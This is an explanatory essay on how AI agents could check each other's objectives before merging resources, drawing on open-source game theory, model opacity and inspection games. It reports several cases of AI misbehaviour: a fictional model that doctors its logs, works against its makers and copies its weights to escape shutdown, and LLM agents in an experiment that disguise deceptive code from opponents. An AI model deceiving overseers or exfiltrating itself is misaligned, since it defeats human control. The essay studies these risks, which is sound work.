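# Checking another AI agent's objectives before a merger: methods, costs and limits

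## Why AI agents might merge, and what each must check first

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. It may book travel, buy supplies, write software or negotiate. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Principals want different things, so two agents that meet while working will often have different goals and still stand to gain from working together. One way to do so is a merger, in which both agents hand their resources (money, computing power, data, control of machines) to a successor agent that pursues an agreed compromise between their objectives. The idea is still theoretical and goes back at least to mailing-list discussions in 2008. It is unclear whether either agent could find out enough about the other to make the handover sensible.

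Suppose one AI agent manages freight for a flower importer, who needs speed, and another does so for a furniture maker, who cares mostly about fuel costs. Each controls lorries, warehouse space and a budget, and both fleets run half-empty lorries along the same roads. The agents could trade, for example by exchanging lorry space tonight for warehouse space next week. Or they could merge, putting both fleets under one planner that weighs the importer's delivery times and the furniture maker's fuel costs in agreed proportions.

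### Trade or merge

Trading has running costs. ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a programme thesis from the British government's research funding agency, lists the main ones: finding the right partner, negotiating terms and enforcing the agreement. ARIA expects AI agents to make all of these costs much lower, but two agents that trade every day would still incur some of them every day.

Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), a short message to a mailing list, compares the two options, starting with companies. Two firms that trade pay for bargaining and contract enforcement, and they miss some good deals because one side knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these losses but raises agency costs, which are the losses an organisation bears because its managers and staff have interests of their own. Companies therefore have to weigh one kind of overhead against the other.

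Dai thought the balance would shift toward merging for AIs. Trade would cost them about as much as it costs firms, but a merged AI need not have managers with private interests, because the two parties can build it to want exactly what they agreed on. The only remaining cost is for each party to verify, while the successor is being built, that it will pursue the agreed goal. If trading costs *c* a month and verification costs *V* once, merging becomes cheaper after *V*/*c* months, so even a large *V* can be worthwhile for agents that expect to deal with each other for decades.

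That sum leaves out the harm a mistake can do, which is greater in a merger than in a trade. If the furniture maker's agent cheats on a trade, the importer's agent loses one consignment and stops dealing with it. If it cheats on a merger, the importer's agent has already given up its lorries and has nothing left to retaliate with. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the general pattern. Repeated dealing gives both sides a reason to behave, and that reason disappears in the last round, when one side has become too strong to punish. Its historical example is European colonisers who broke treaties with Native American peoples once those peoples could no longer resist. A merger is a last round by design. Dai's saving on agency costs also depends on the verification having worked, because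 if the successor's goal is slightly wrong, nobody is left to dismiss it as they would a disloyal manager.

Dai also described a variant without a new agent, in which each party rewrites itself to pursue the common goal. Someone has to confirm that both did so. Dai suggested a trusted third party, but noted that there isn't one when only two agents remain.

### What a compromise between two goals looks like

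An agent's objective is what its choices promote, including in situations it has not yet faced. This may differ from its instructions and from its own description of its goals. Theorists usually represent an objective by a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent takes each available action, multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability under the action, and adds up the results. It then chooses the action with the highest total.

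In this language Dai's merger is one line. If the two agents have utility functions *U*₁ and *U*₂, the successor maximises

*U* = *s* × *U*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *U*₂

where *s*, a number between 0 and 1, is the share that the parties agree to give the first agent's goal.

*Values handshakes*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, quotes the best-known illustration, which comes from the writer Scott Alexander. One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants thumbtacks. Both can predict that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they rewrite themselves into one AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. Alexander argues that this is better than a treaty dividing the territory because the merged AI can put every resource to its best use without trading and meets outside threats as a single force.

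Some invented figures show where the first advantage comes from. Suppose there are 100 tonnes of wire and 100 tonnes of sheet metal. A tonne of wire makes 10,000 paperclips or 2,000 thumbtacks, and a tonne of sheet metal makes 2,000 paperclips or 10,000 thumbtacks. If each AI takes half of both materials and they never trade, each ends up with 600,000 of the thing it wants. A successor with *s* = 0.6 turns all the wire into paperclips and all the sheet metal into thumbtacks, and makes a million of each.

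The same formula gives one party nothing when the resources are uniform. If every tonne of metal can make 10,000 of either product, a tonne of paperclips adds 6,000 to the successor's total and a tonne of thumbtacks adds 4,000. The successor therefore makes only paperclips, and the thumbtack AI would never have agreed to the merger. To get Alexander's 60-40 mix, the parties need another rule, such as a fixed quota or a lottery that settles beforehand which goal prevails. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, also reported that two agents that are rational by ordinary decision theory may find no rational successor that both would accept, yet agree on one that violates the theory's standards. So each party may have to verify something stranger than a weighted sum.

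Utility numbers also have no natural unit. Multiplying every number in the paperclip AI's function by ten doesn't change its own choices, but it makes its goal count ten times as much in the sum above. The parties therefore need a common scale. An agent can tilt the compromise by exaggerating how strong its preferences are, even if it truthfully reports what it prefers.

### Why nobody can look up a learned objective

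Checking another agent's objectives would be easier if each agent's utility function were written as a line of code in its program. The checking agent could ask the other agent for its program, find that line, and confirm that the rest of the program follows it.

Present-day agents contain no line of code that states their objective. They run on neural networks, whose behaviour depends on weights, often hundreds of billions of learned numbers that training adjusts little by little until the outputs score well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, says that researchers can sometimes find features inside a network that go with particular inputs or outputs, and can switch those features on. But it says no one can be certain why a model made a given choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training.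 The definition of an objective includes behaviour in such situations, and control over a merged pool of resources would be one of them.

The proposal draws a second consequence, which bears on the successor. Since nobody understands the weights well enough, nobody can edit them by hand to install a chosen goal. Two agents that settle on *s* = 0.6 cannot type it in. They would have to train a successor towards the compromise and then find out what they got. (Engineers do already average the weights of separate networks, and call it model merging. That combines skills, and settles nothing about whose goal the result will serve.)

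A checking agent that has confirmed which model it is dealing with may still not know what that particular instance is trying to do. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, gives the example of two running instances of Anthropic's model Claude with identical weights, one prompted to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to book one to Copenhagen. According to the paper, it is hard to say whether both would be content as long as somebody books a flight or each would insist on its own destination.

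### Five facts to establish

Each agent in a merger checks the other, so each is both a checking agent and a counterpart. A checking agent may need to know five things before it gives anything up.

1. The model it inspected is the model that is running. A counterpart could submit one set of weights for examination and act through another, or run the right weights under a different prompt.
2. What the counterpart wants. This includes what it will want later, after it has learned more or changed itself. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes a paperclip maximiser that rewrites its own utility function, and makes it easier for humans to understand, because it calculates that the change will lead to more paperclips.
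3. What the successor will want. Two honest parties can still build something that pursues neither goal, or pursues the compromise only under the conditions in which they tested it.
4. The counterpart hands over everything it promised. Undeclared funds or hidden computing power would leave it able to act against the successor later.
5. No other copy of the counterpart stays outside the deal. Weights are a file. A copy on a rented server could go on working for the counterpart's original goal at full strength, while the successor gives that same goal its agreed share as well.

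Not every merger needs all five. If the parties build their successor together from nothing, they may not need to know much about each other's minds. If a checking agent somehow knew that its counterpart was honest, it could take its word about resources and copies. Otherwise it needs an inventory of them, which is a separate task from studying the counterpart's mind. ARIA distinguishes black-box access, where one agent sees only what another does with given inputs, from white-box access, where it can also see the code and simulate the other's behaviour. Neither kind of access shows how many lorries the program controls or how many servers hold a copy of it.

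In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a piece of fiction from early 2026, officials know which AI model they are testing but are unsure of its objectives and wrong about how many copies exist. The American government orders two rival models, Elara-3 and Agent-4, to examine each other. Officials start isolated copies of both, so they know which models are under test. Over a week the models run hundreds of tests, search each other's memories and scrutinise each other's reasoning. Elara-3 becomes confident, correctly, that Agent-4 is working against its makers. The human experts who must rule on the matter find the results ambiguous, because Agent-4 has doctored its logs beforehand and keeps pointing to whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3. The government shuts Agent-4 down anyway. By then Chinese hackers have stolen a copy with Agent-4's help, and before that copy is frozen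 too, it sends its weights to cryptocurrency-mining farms and cloud providers around the world.

Later in the story, Agent-4, Elara-3 and a Chinese model jointly design a new AI to enforce a division of outer space among them. Each keeps its own goal, so this is not a full merger, but the checking problem is the same. When they finish, they are only fairly certain that the new AI has the goals they intended. The accompanying treaty also depends on keeping undeclared computing power below 5% of the world's AI total, a limit that intelligence agencies can only hope they have met. Because the story is invented, it is not evidence of how likely any of this is, but it does show that passing one check does not guarantee passing the next.

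Researchers disagree about whether it would be practical for agents to settle all five. Dai expected that verifying a successor would be fairly easy, and concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single one. Yudkowsky and Soares, on If Anyone Builds It, hold that two superintelligences could read each other's minds well enough to make deals stick, or could supervise the building of a third that both trust, although humans could do neither with an AI. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, raises the possibility that AIs will monitor one another's thoughts so closely that deception becomes practically impossible, and that they will merge where humans would trade. Those who are doubtful cite the opacity of agents' goals and the incentive to lie about them. *How to Count AIs* predicts that agents unsure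 of a collaborator's intentions will hedge as people do, by granting narrow permissions that expire and keeping broad ones for agents whose goals they are confident they share. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes weights as unreadable, which supports the same caution, but it concerns what human observers can see and leaves open how much more another AI could see.

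## What cooperation theory assumes when agents read each other's code

A merger resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory in which two players choose once, at the same moment, whether to cooperate or defect. In a merger, cooperating means handing over the promised resources and defecting means holding them back. The payoffs below are the conventional ones, and the first number in each cell goes to the importer's agent.

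| | Furniture maker's agent cooperates | Furniture maker's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Importer's agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Importer's agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the furniture maker's agent cooperates, the importer's agent gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the furniture maker's agent defects, the importer's agent gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The importer's agent therefore does better by defecting in both cases. The same is true of the furniture maker's agent, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice. Because a merger is a last round, the threat of retaliation can't deter either agent from defecting.

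Open-source game theory is the study of games whose players can read each other's decision procedures. Some of its results show that strangers can cooperate in a single round with no court to enforce the deal, which looks very encouraging for agents that want to merge. However, these results rest on assumptions that suit short programs and mostly fail for large neural networks.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

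In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program to a shared computer instead of choosing an action. The computer can run the programs and also compare their text. A player can therefore submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

If both players submit it, the texts match and each gets 3. If the furniture maker's agent submits anything else, the texts differ, the importer's program defects, and the furniture maker's agent gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by replacing its own program, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. Reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source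 Game Theory*.

Tennenholtz extended the result to other games. Program equilibria can sustain any payoffs that the game can produce, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to punish it. Many different splits of the gains from a merger may meet this condition, so the agents would still have to bargain over which one to write into their programs.

The scheme's weakness is that it compares only the programs' text. If one programmer adds a blank line, the programs no longer match, so both defect and each side gets 1. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, liken a population of such programs to cliques at war. A player could add a list of other approved programs, but someone would have to work out beforehand which ones belong on it. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if both programs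 do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes unless some random stopping rule breaks the loop.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues replaced the comparison with a proof. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove from the other program's code that the other will cooperate with it. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a version with limited computing power, called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC checks whether any string of text up to a set length *k* is a valid proof that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

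DUPOC cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate, so no opponent can exploit it as long as its rules of proof never prove anything false.

Two DUPOCs cooperate with each other, provided *k* is large enough. This is hard to foresee because each cooperates only if it first proves that the other will. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would defect.

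The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, if you can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then you can prove the statement itself. Applied to the two DUPOCs, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a short proof that both agents cooperate.
2. Each agent's search would find it, and would learn from it that the other agent cooperates.
3. Each agent would then cooperate, because its code makes it cooperate when it finds such a proof.
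4. So a proof that both cooperate would make it true that both cooperate. Anyone can confirm this much by reading the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, a proof that both cooperate therefore exists. The agents find it and cooperate.

The last step seems unjustified, since the first step only supposed that there was a proof. The theorem solves this problem by using a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence is verified, the agents will cooperate." If someone has verified this sentence, the agents can verify that they will cooperate, and they then do so. Verifying the sentence would therefore lead to cooperation, which is what the sentence states, so the sentence is true. This reasoning itself verifies the sentence, so the agents cooperate.

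The two programs don't need to have the same text. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, and so do some that use different systems of logic. The argument also holds when the programs act with some randomness. Critch and colleagues describe a DUPOC that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q* itself. When two of these play each other, both cooperate at least 2*q* − 1 of the time, which is 90% when *q* is 0.95.

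The same logic can also work against cooperation. Critch and colleagues define a mirror image of DUPOC called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". CUPOD never takes advantage of a cooperator, yet two CUPODs defect against each other. All five steps still hold with "defect" in place of "cooperate", so a proof that both defect exists, and both find it. They get 1 each, while two DUPOCs get 3 each. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first consider switching from a rule like CUPOD to one like DUPOC. Two agents that cooperate only because neither understands the other could stop cooperating when they reveal their code.

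Critch and colleagues conjectured that when a DUPOC meets a CUPOD, the DUPOC defects and the CUPOD cooperates, but they could not prove it. The question stayed open for four years, although each program is about five lines long. Duclaux and colleagues settled it in November 2026, using a framework they built in the proof checker Lean.

Readable code does not protect an agent that would give its resources to anyone. Barasz and colleagues consider it wasteful that FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against the program that always cooperates, for a payoff of 5.

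### Four assumptions, and what a large network does to them

These results depend on four assumptions:

1. The code a player shows is the code that acts.
2. The other player can read that code and reason about it.
3. Reading is free.
4. The code doesn't change after the other player has read it.

Tennenholtz's shared computer satisfies the first assumption because it receives one file from each player, compares the files and runs them. Agents that work for different companies have no such computer, so the counterpart may be running different weights or a different prompt from the ones it showed. The checking agent would need separate evidence that the code it saw is the code that is running.

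Reasoning about code is hard even for ordinary programs, and no general method can work out what an arbitrary program will do. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played at random.

The problem is worse for neural networks. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, give two reasons why one network can't usefully take another's weights as input. First, a network has to grow to take in billions of weights, and if the other network must read it in return, that one has to grow as well, and so on. Second, many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. A layer of 1,000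 units can be ordered in 1,000! ways, a number with 2,568 digits. An agent that applied Tennenholtz's rule to weights could therefore reject a counterpart that behaves exactly as it does in every situation.

DUPOC would do no better. As Critch and colleagues note, it defects against a cooperative opponent if the opponent's code is too tangled for it to find the proof. It would find no proof for an honest counterpart made of hundreds of billions of unexplained numbers, so it would defect. Critch and colleagues think their results may extend beyond formal logic to any agent that can represent programs, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about how much effort a derivation takes. A capable language model might qualify, but its abilities as a reader wouldn't make the other agent's weights any clearer.

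The theory ignores the computation needed to read another agent's code, because the payoff table has no entry for it. DUPOC's search for a proof is extremely slow, because an alphabet of 100 characters gives 10⁴⁰ strings of length 20, and real proofs are much longer. Critch and colleagues point out that the designer chooses the search order, and that two DUPOCs that happened to try the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. This suggests a faster arrangement in which the counterpart writes the proof and the checking agent only has to check it. That requires a proof to hand over, and there isn't one for the general behaviour of a large language model.

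The last assumption holds in the prisoner's dilemma because the game ends after the programs run once. An agent built on a neural network may get a new prompt tomorrow and more training next month. The parties could agree to freeze the weights, but neither agent could then learn from experience by retraining, and their memories and instructions would still change.

A merger also requires knowledge of the other agent's objectives, which the theory isn't meant to provide. DUPOC establishes only what its opponent will do in one game whose payoffs are known in advance. That might be enough to confirm that a counterpart will transfer its lorries tonight, but the importer's agent still would not know whether a successor will keep to the agreed compromise in ten years, in circumstances nobody listed.

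### Replacing the weights with something readable

Researchers have nevertheless got learned agents to play open-source games, mostly by giving the opponent something other than weights to read. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write short Python programs that played for the models, and each program received its opponent's source code.

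They first tested whether language models can read such code. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked twelve models to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers had removed the comments and disguised the class names, and 84% of the time after they had replaced nearly every name with a random string, so it was mostly following the logic rather than the names. Models did worse on programs that involve chance. Today's models would probably beat these scores, but the library programs are short, averaging 76 lines, and weren't written to deceive.

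In the main experiment, pairs of agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for ten matches in a row. Before each match, they saw the opponent's previous program and the results so far. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, told others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and told the rest that they could mislead the opponent, including through how their code looked. The games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins and a player loses two points whenever the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour.

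The agents that were permitted to deceive did so. In one Coin Game match, an agent noticed that its opponent followed a simple greedy rule, and planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move and pick the best reply. To hide this, it planned to reuse the opponent's helper functions so that the program would look familiar, include a decoy function with "naive greedy" in its name, and never mention simulation. The finished program left out the decoy but still predicted the opponent's move, under bland names such as "score_after". It was under 60 lines long, so a patient reader could still have found the trick. In a neural network, the same calculation might be spread over millions of weights, with no line of code that shows it.

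The deceptive agents did not score much more than their opponents, though they and the plain score-maximisers did take some advantage of the cooperative agents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the score-maximisers came to dominate. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population was stable, but so was an all-deceptive one. Readable code was therefore not enough to eliminate deceivers. The programs used each other's code most in the first match. After that, the agents relied more on the record of earlier play, which two agents meeting for a one-off merger may not have.

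A smaller experiment addressed the brittleness of exact copying. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for programs that cooperate with similar programs, and had pairs of them play 20-round matches without prior coordination. Over ten matches, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. However, both sides were trying to cooperate. A deceiver could write a program that resembles its opponent's except for the line that decides whether it cooperates.

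The opponent can read the program but still cannot interpret the weights of the language model that wrote it and will rewrite it before the next match. That is fine for a ten-round game in which only the program acts. Merging agents could use the same method for narrow promises, for instance by having a short script that both have read carry out the transfer of the lorries. The method cannot cover everything an agent will do, because an agent that needs a neural network does things that a short script cannot specify.

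Lin and colleagues make the same substitution because they consider weights unreadable. In their method, a language model reads the opponent's program, writes a reply to it, and revises that reply using any error messages and a record of how the game went. The two sides take turns. With o4-mini, this quickly found the best outcome in three simple games in which both players receive the same payoff. In a harder task, where two agents on a grid have to collect food together, results varied widely from one revision to the next and got worse towards the end. All of these tasks are purely cooperative, and Lin and colleagues justify the open exchange of code partly because nobody in such settings has a reason to deceive. The results therefore provide little evidence about how the method would work with a counterpart that might be lying.

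Glass replaces code with plain English. Each player is a short document, such as "share with the recipient if and only if the recipient would share with you", and a language model reads both documents and decides whether the first player shares a sum of money or keeps it. In a tournament of nine strategies, that mirror rule came first and always keeping the money came last. Two players no longer need matching wording or a proof to cooperate, but the model sometimes misreads a cooperative strategy as hostile. The document can't be a lie in this game because the model acts on whatever it contains, whereas a real counterpart's description of itself doesn't determine what it does.

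### Keeping the parameters

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, stay closer to how networks work. Each player is a number, θ, which learning adjusts little by little to raise that player's own payoff. The probability that player 1 cooperates is

*p*₁ = σ(θ₁ + γθ₂)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and γ, the coupling, sets how strongly a player responds to the other's number. Player 2 follows the same rule with the numbers swapped. If γ is zero, neither responds to the other, and both learn to defect.

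Suppose both players start out cooperating half the time, and player 1 raises its number slightly. It now cooperates a little more often, which costs it 2 points per unit of probability if the other cooperates (3 instead of 5) and 1 point if the other defects (0 instead of 1), or 1.5 on average. But player 2 responds by cooperating more as well, by γ times as much. That is worth 3 or 4 points to player 1, depending on its own move, or 3.5 on average. Raising the number pays if 3.5γ is more than 1.5, so the threshold is γ = 3/7, or about 0.43. For a general prisoner's dilemma, in which *T* is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating against a defector, the formula is

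γ* = (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*) / (*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*)

In simulations, learning switched from defection to cooperation very close to this value.

The threshold gives only the initial direction of learning. Todorov and colleagues found that full cooperation is an equilibrium at a coupling of 1.5 but not at 0.7, even though 0.7 is well above the threshold of 3/7. At 0.7, once both players cooperate fully, either can gain about one point by lowering its number again. A checking agent that watched its counterpart learn to cooperate therefore could not conclude from this that the cooperation would last.

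Todorov and colleagues also tried a version in which a small neural network helps turn the two numbers into behaviour and the coupling is learned. Learning led to cooperation when it began with a strong coupling, but did not reliably do so when it began with none, even though the network could represent cooperation. Two selfish agents that could read each other might therefore never learn to use that ability.

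This model includes the agents' parameters but assumes they are readable. Each of the two players has a single number, and a rule turns the two numbers into behaviour. The checking agent has no usable version of that rule for a network with hundreds of billions of weights. Todorov and colleagues suggest that later work could have agents certify particular properties of themselves instead of disclosing every parameter.

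Agents may also be able to cooperate with much less information. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) gives each agent one number that measures how similar the two agents are. It proves that this allows the same cooperative outcomes as full access to code or weights, and reports that simple learning methods can find them. Duclaux and colleagues let each program act on a belief about its opponent, which might come from questioning it or from knowing its model family. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, programs cooperated more when they could find out more about each other. Both models take the source of the information as given. In a merger, much of it would come from the other agent, which would choose what to show if it wanted to deceive.

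## How much checking is worth paying for

Open-source game theory treats reading another agent's code as free. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) instead studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other, which means running a copy of its program to see what it is about to do.

Their main example is a trust game. Alice has savings of $100,000, and a company offers her an AI agent to manage them. If the agent is honest, it earns a profit of $50,000, which Alice and the company split. If the company has told it to betray her, it takes the savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. Alice can also walk away. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

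| | Counterpart is honest | Counterpart betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Like an agent checking another before a merger, Alice could gain a moderate amount or lose everything she hands over. The game is simpler than a merger because only she is at risk and only she can check.

If Alice trusted the counterpart without checking, it would get 150 by betraying her and 25 by being honest. It would betray her, so she walks away and both get nothing.

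### The trust game with a perfect check

Now suppose Alice can pay 7 for a perfect check that shows what the counterpart will do. The counterpart either doesn't know that she has checked or can't react to it. Alice trusts the counterpart if the check shows it will be honest, and walks away otherwise.

Alice won't check every time. If the counterpart were always honest, she could save 7 by skipping the check, but if she always skipped it, the counterpart would betray her. In equilibrium, both sides therefore choose at random, each with odds that leave the other nothing to gain by changing strategy.

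Let the counterpart betray with probability *d*. Alice's average payoffs are:

- 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* if she trusts without checking
- 25(1 − *d*) − 7 if she checks first

Alice does equally well checking or not when 100*d* = 7, where *d* is the probability that the counterpart betrays her, so the counterpart betrays 7% of the time. If Alice checks with probability *s*, an honest counterpart gets 25 whether or not she checks. A betrayer gets 150 if she doesn't check and nothing if she does, which averages 150(1 − *s*). The honest and betraying payoffs are equal when *s* = 5/6.

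Alice's payoff is then 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25, and the counterpart's is 25. Both do better than the zero they would get without a check. Alice skips the check one time in six, so some betrayals still succeed, but only in about 1.2% of meetings.

A lower price would not make Alice check more often, because her checking rate of 5/6 depends only on what the counterpart can earn, 25 or 150. But if the price fell from 7 to 1, the counterpart would betray only 1% of the time and Alice's payoff would rise to 23.75.

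Ticket inspections follow the same pattern in *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), which models them as a game between a transport authority and its passengers. In equilibrium, the share of passengers who travel without a ticket equals the cost of inspecting one passenger divided by the fine, just as Alice's counterpart betrays at a rate of 7/100. The fines should then exactly cover the cost of the inspectors, but in Munich they covered about half. Avenhaus suspects this was partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before being checked, an advantage a counterpart would also have if it could recognise a check.

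Alice would do even better if she could commit to a rate of checking. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), which studies inspectors with a limited number of visits, calls this inspector leadership. The inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules while inspections remain, and the inspector's payoff rises. If Alice committed to checking slightly more than 5/6 of the time, the counterpart would do better by being honest than by betraying her, so it would never betray her. Her average payoff per meeting would be about 19.2, after subtracting 5.8 for checks.

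The trust game also has a bad equilibrium, in which the counterpart usually betrays and Alice, expecting this, walks away without checking. It holds whenever the counterpart betrays at least 72% of the time, because at most a 28% chance of earning 25 is worth no more than the 7 that the check costs. Both get nothing, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. If Alice is certain of betrayal, she won't pay anything for a check, so two agents that expect betrayal from each other can fail to merge however cheap checking becomes.

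### The price at which checking stops paying

The same steps work for any gain *g*, loss *L* and price *c*. The counterpart betrays with probability *c*/*L*, so the checking agent's payoff is

*g*(1 − *c*/*L*) − *c*

This reaches zero at the price

*c*\* = *gL* / (*g* + *L*)

For Alice, *c*\* is 25 × 100 / 125 = 20. Above that price she does better to walk away.

A perfect check is never worth more than 20 to Alice, whatever she believes about the counterpart. At that price, the counterpart betrays 20% of the time, and Alice gets zero on average whether she trusts without checking, checks, or walks away. The check would be worth less if she thought betrayal was less likely, because she would lose less by trusting without checking. It would also be worth less if she thought betrayal was more likely, because the check would be less likely to lead to a deal.

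As the possible loss grows, *c*\* rises towards *g*. With a gain of 25, it is 24.4 for a loss of 1,000 and 24.9 for a loss of 10,000. A greater danger does not make the deal harder, because a perfect check removes the danger completely. The check therefore blocks a deal only if it costs nearly the whole gain. If merging their fleets would save the flower importer $2 million, its agent could spend almost that much on a perfect check of the furniture maker's agent and still gain from the merger.

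That conclusion assumes that the counterpart adjusts its behaviour to the checks. If 90% of counterparts were deceivers regardless of the checks, nine checks in ten would end without a deal, and a perfect check would be worth only a tenth of the gain.

Checking can also harm both sides. Kovařík and colleagues describe two partners who can each earn 100 from a business. The first partner locks the profits behind a random four-letter password. The second could take all 200 by guessing it, but the odds are 1 in 456,976 and a wrong guess means jail. If the second partner can't simulate the first, he doesn't guess, and the business goes ahead. If he can run a cheap, perfect simulation, he can learn the password. The first partner foresees the theft and refuses to start the business, so each misses out on 100. An agent that opened its memory to a counterpart before a merger might expose the keys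 to its accounts in the same way.

In some games, the best price for simulation is neither zero nor prohibitive. In one, the player who may be simulated chooses between the password business and a rigged guessing game that takes 150 from the other player. If simulation is impossible, the first player would choose the rigged game, so the other player stays out. If simulation is free, the first player's password isn't safe, so the first player stays out. At a price of 101, simulation costs slightly more than the extra 100 that theft would bring, but it is still worth the other player's while to buy it occasionally as protection against the rigged game. Some theft still happens, but the players end up with about 100 and 75.

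### A counterpart that leaves its choice to chance

A perfect check predicts the counterpart's action, but a more realistic one might reveal only the probability of each action, because a program can use a source of randomness that no inspector can predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can make the check useless.

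Their trust game has slightly different numbers. Honesty earns each side 20, the check costs 2, and if the counterpart betrays Alice, she loses 100 and it gains 100. Suppose the counterpart replaces a program that is always honest with one that is honest 99% of the time. Alice would still trust it after checking. At 85%, trusting earns her exactly the 2 she spent on the check. The counterpart can go lower still, because Alice can't recover the 2 by walking away. Once she has checked, she will trust any program that is honest more than 83.3% of the time, since that beats walking away.

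At 83.3%, however, trusting earns her nothing on average, so she never recovers the cost of the check. She foresees this, so she doesn't buy the check and walks away, as in the original game.

The check becomes useful again if Alice can trust partially. Suppose partial trust earns each side 10 if the counterpart is honest, but Alice loses 25 if it isn't. The counterpart then has to be honest about 88% of the time, because if the check showed a lower rate, Alice would give only partial trust, which is worth less to the counterpart. At 88%, full trust earns her 5.9 on average, which is more than the check costs. In equilibrium, the counterpart uses the 88% program 92% of the time, and otherwise uses one that always betrays. Alice sometimes checks and otherwise gives partial trust without checking, which earns her about 3.4 on average. Merging agents could create a similar middle option by transferring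 their resources in stages.

One advantage of a check that can't predict random choices is that it can't reveal a randomly generated password, so agents can still do the business that perfect simulation would make impossible.

Kovařík and colleagues also point out that the checked party can influence the price of the check. A counterpart that wants Alice's trust might make its program easier to analyse or even subsidise the check, while a hostile one might make its program harder to analyse. In the first trust game, a check costing 30 would be too expensive for Alice alone. If the counterpart paid half, whatever the check found, Alice would average 6.25 and the counterpart 12.5.

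The subsidy would tempt Alice to check carelessly and keep some of the money, so Kovařík and colleagues doubt that the price can fall to zero. A deceiver might be glad to pay for a careless check.

### What an unreliable check has to achieve

Economists have studied the separate problems of costly and unreliable checking in games where one player moves first and benefits if the other sees the move. According to Morgan and Vardy (2013), even a small charge for looking can leave both players with the payoffs they would get if the move were hidden. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that slight noise in the observation also removes the first mover's advantage.

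In both cases, the second player is already sure what the first will do, so it won't pay to check and will dismiss a surprising observation as an error. This lets the first player cheat. The trust game avoids this problem because the counterpart betrays just often enough to make checks worth paying for. Similarly, a checking agent has reason to heed an unreliable check if it knows that some counterparts are deceptive.

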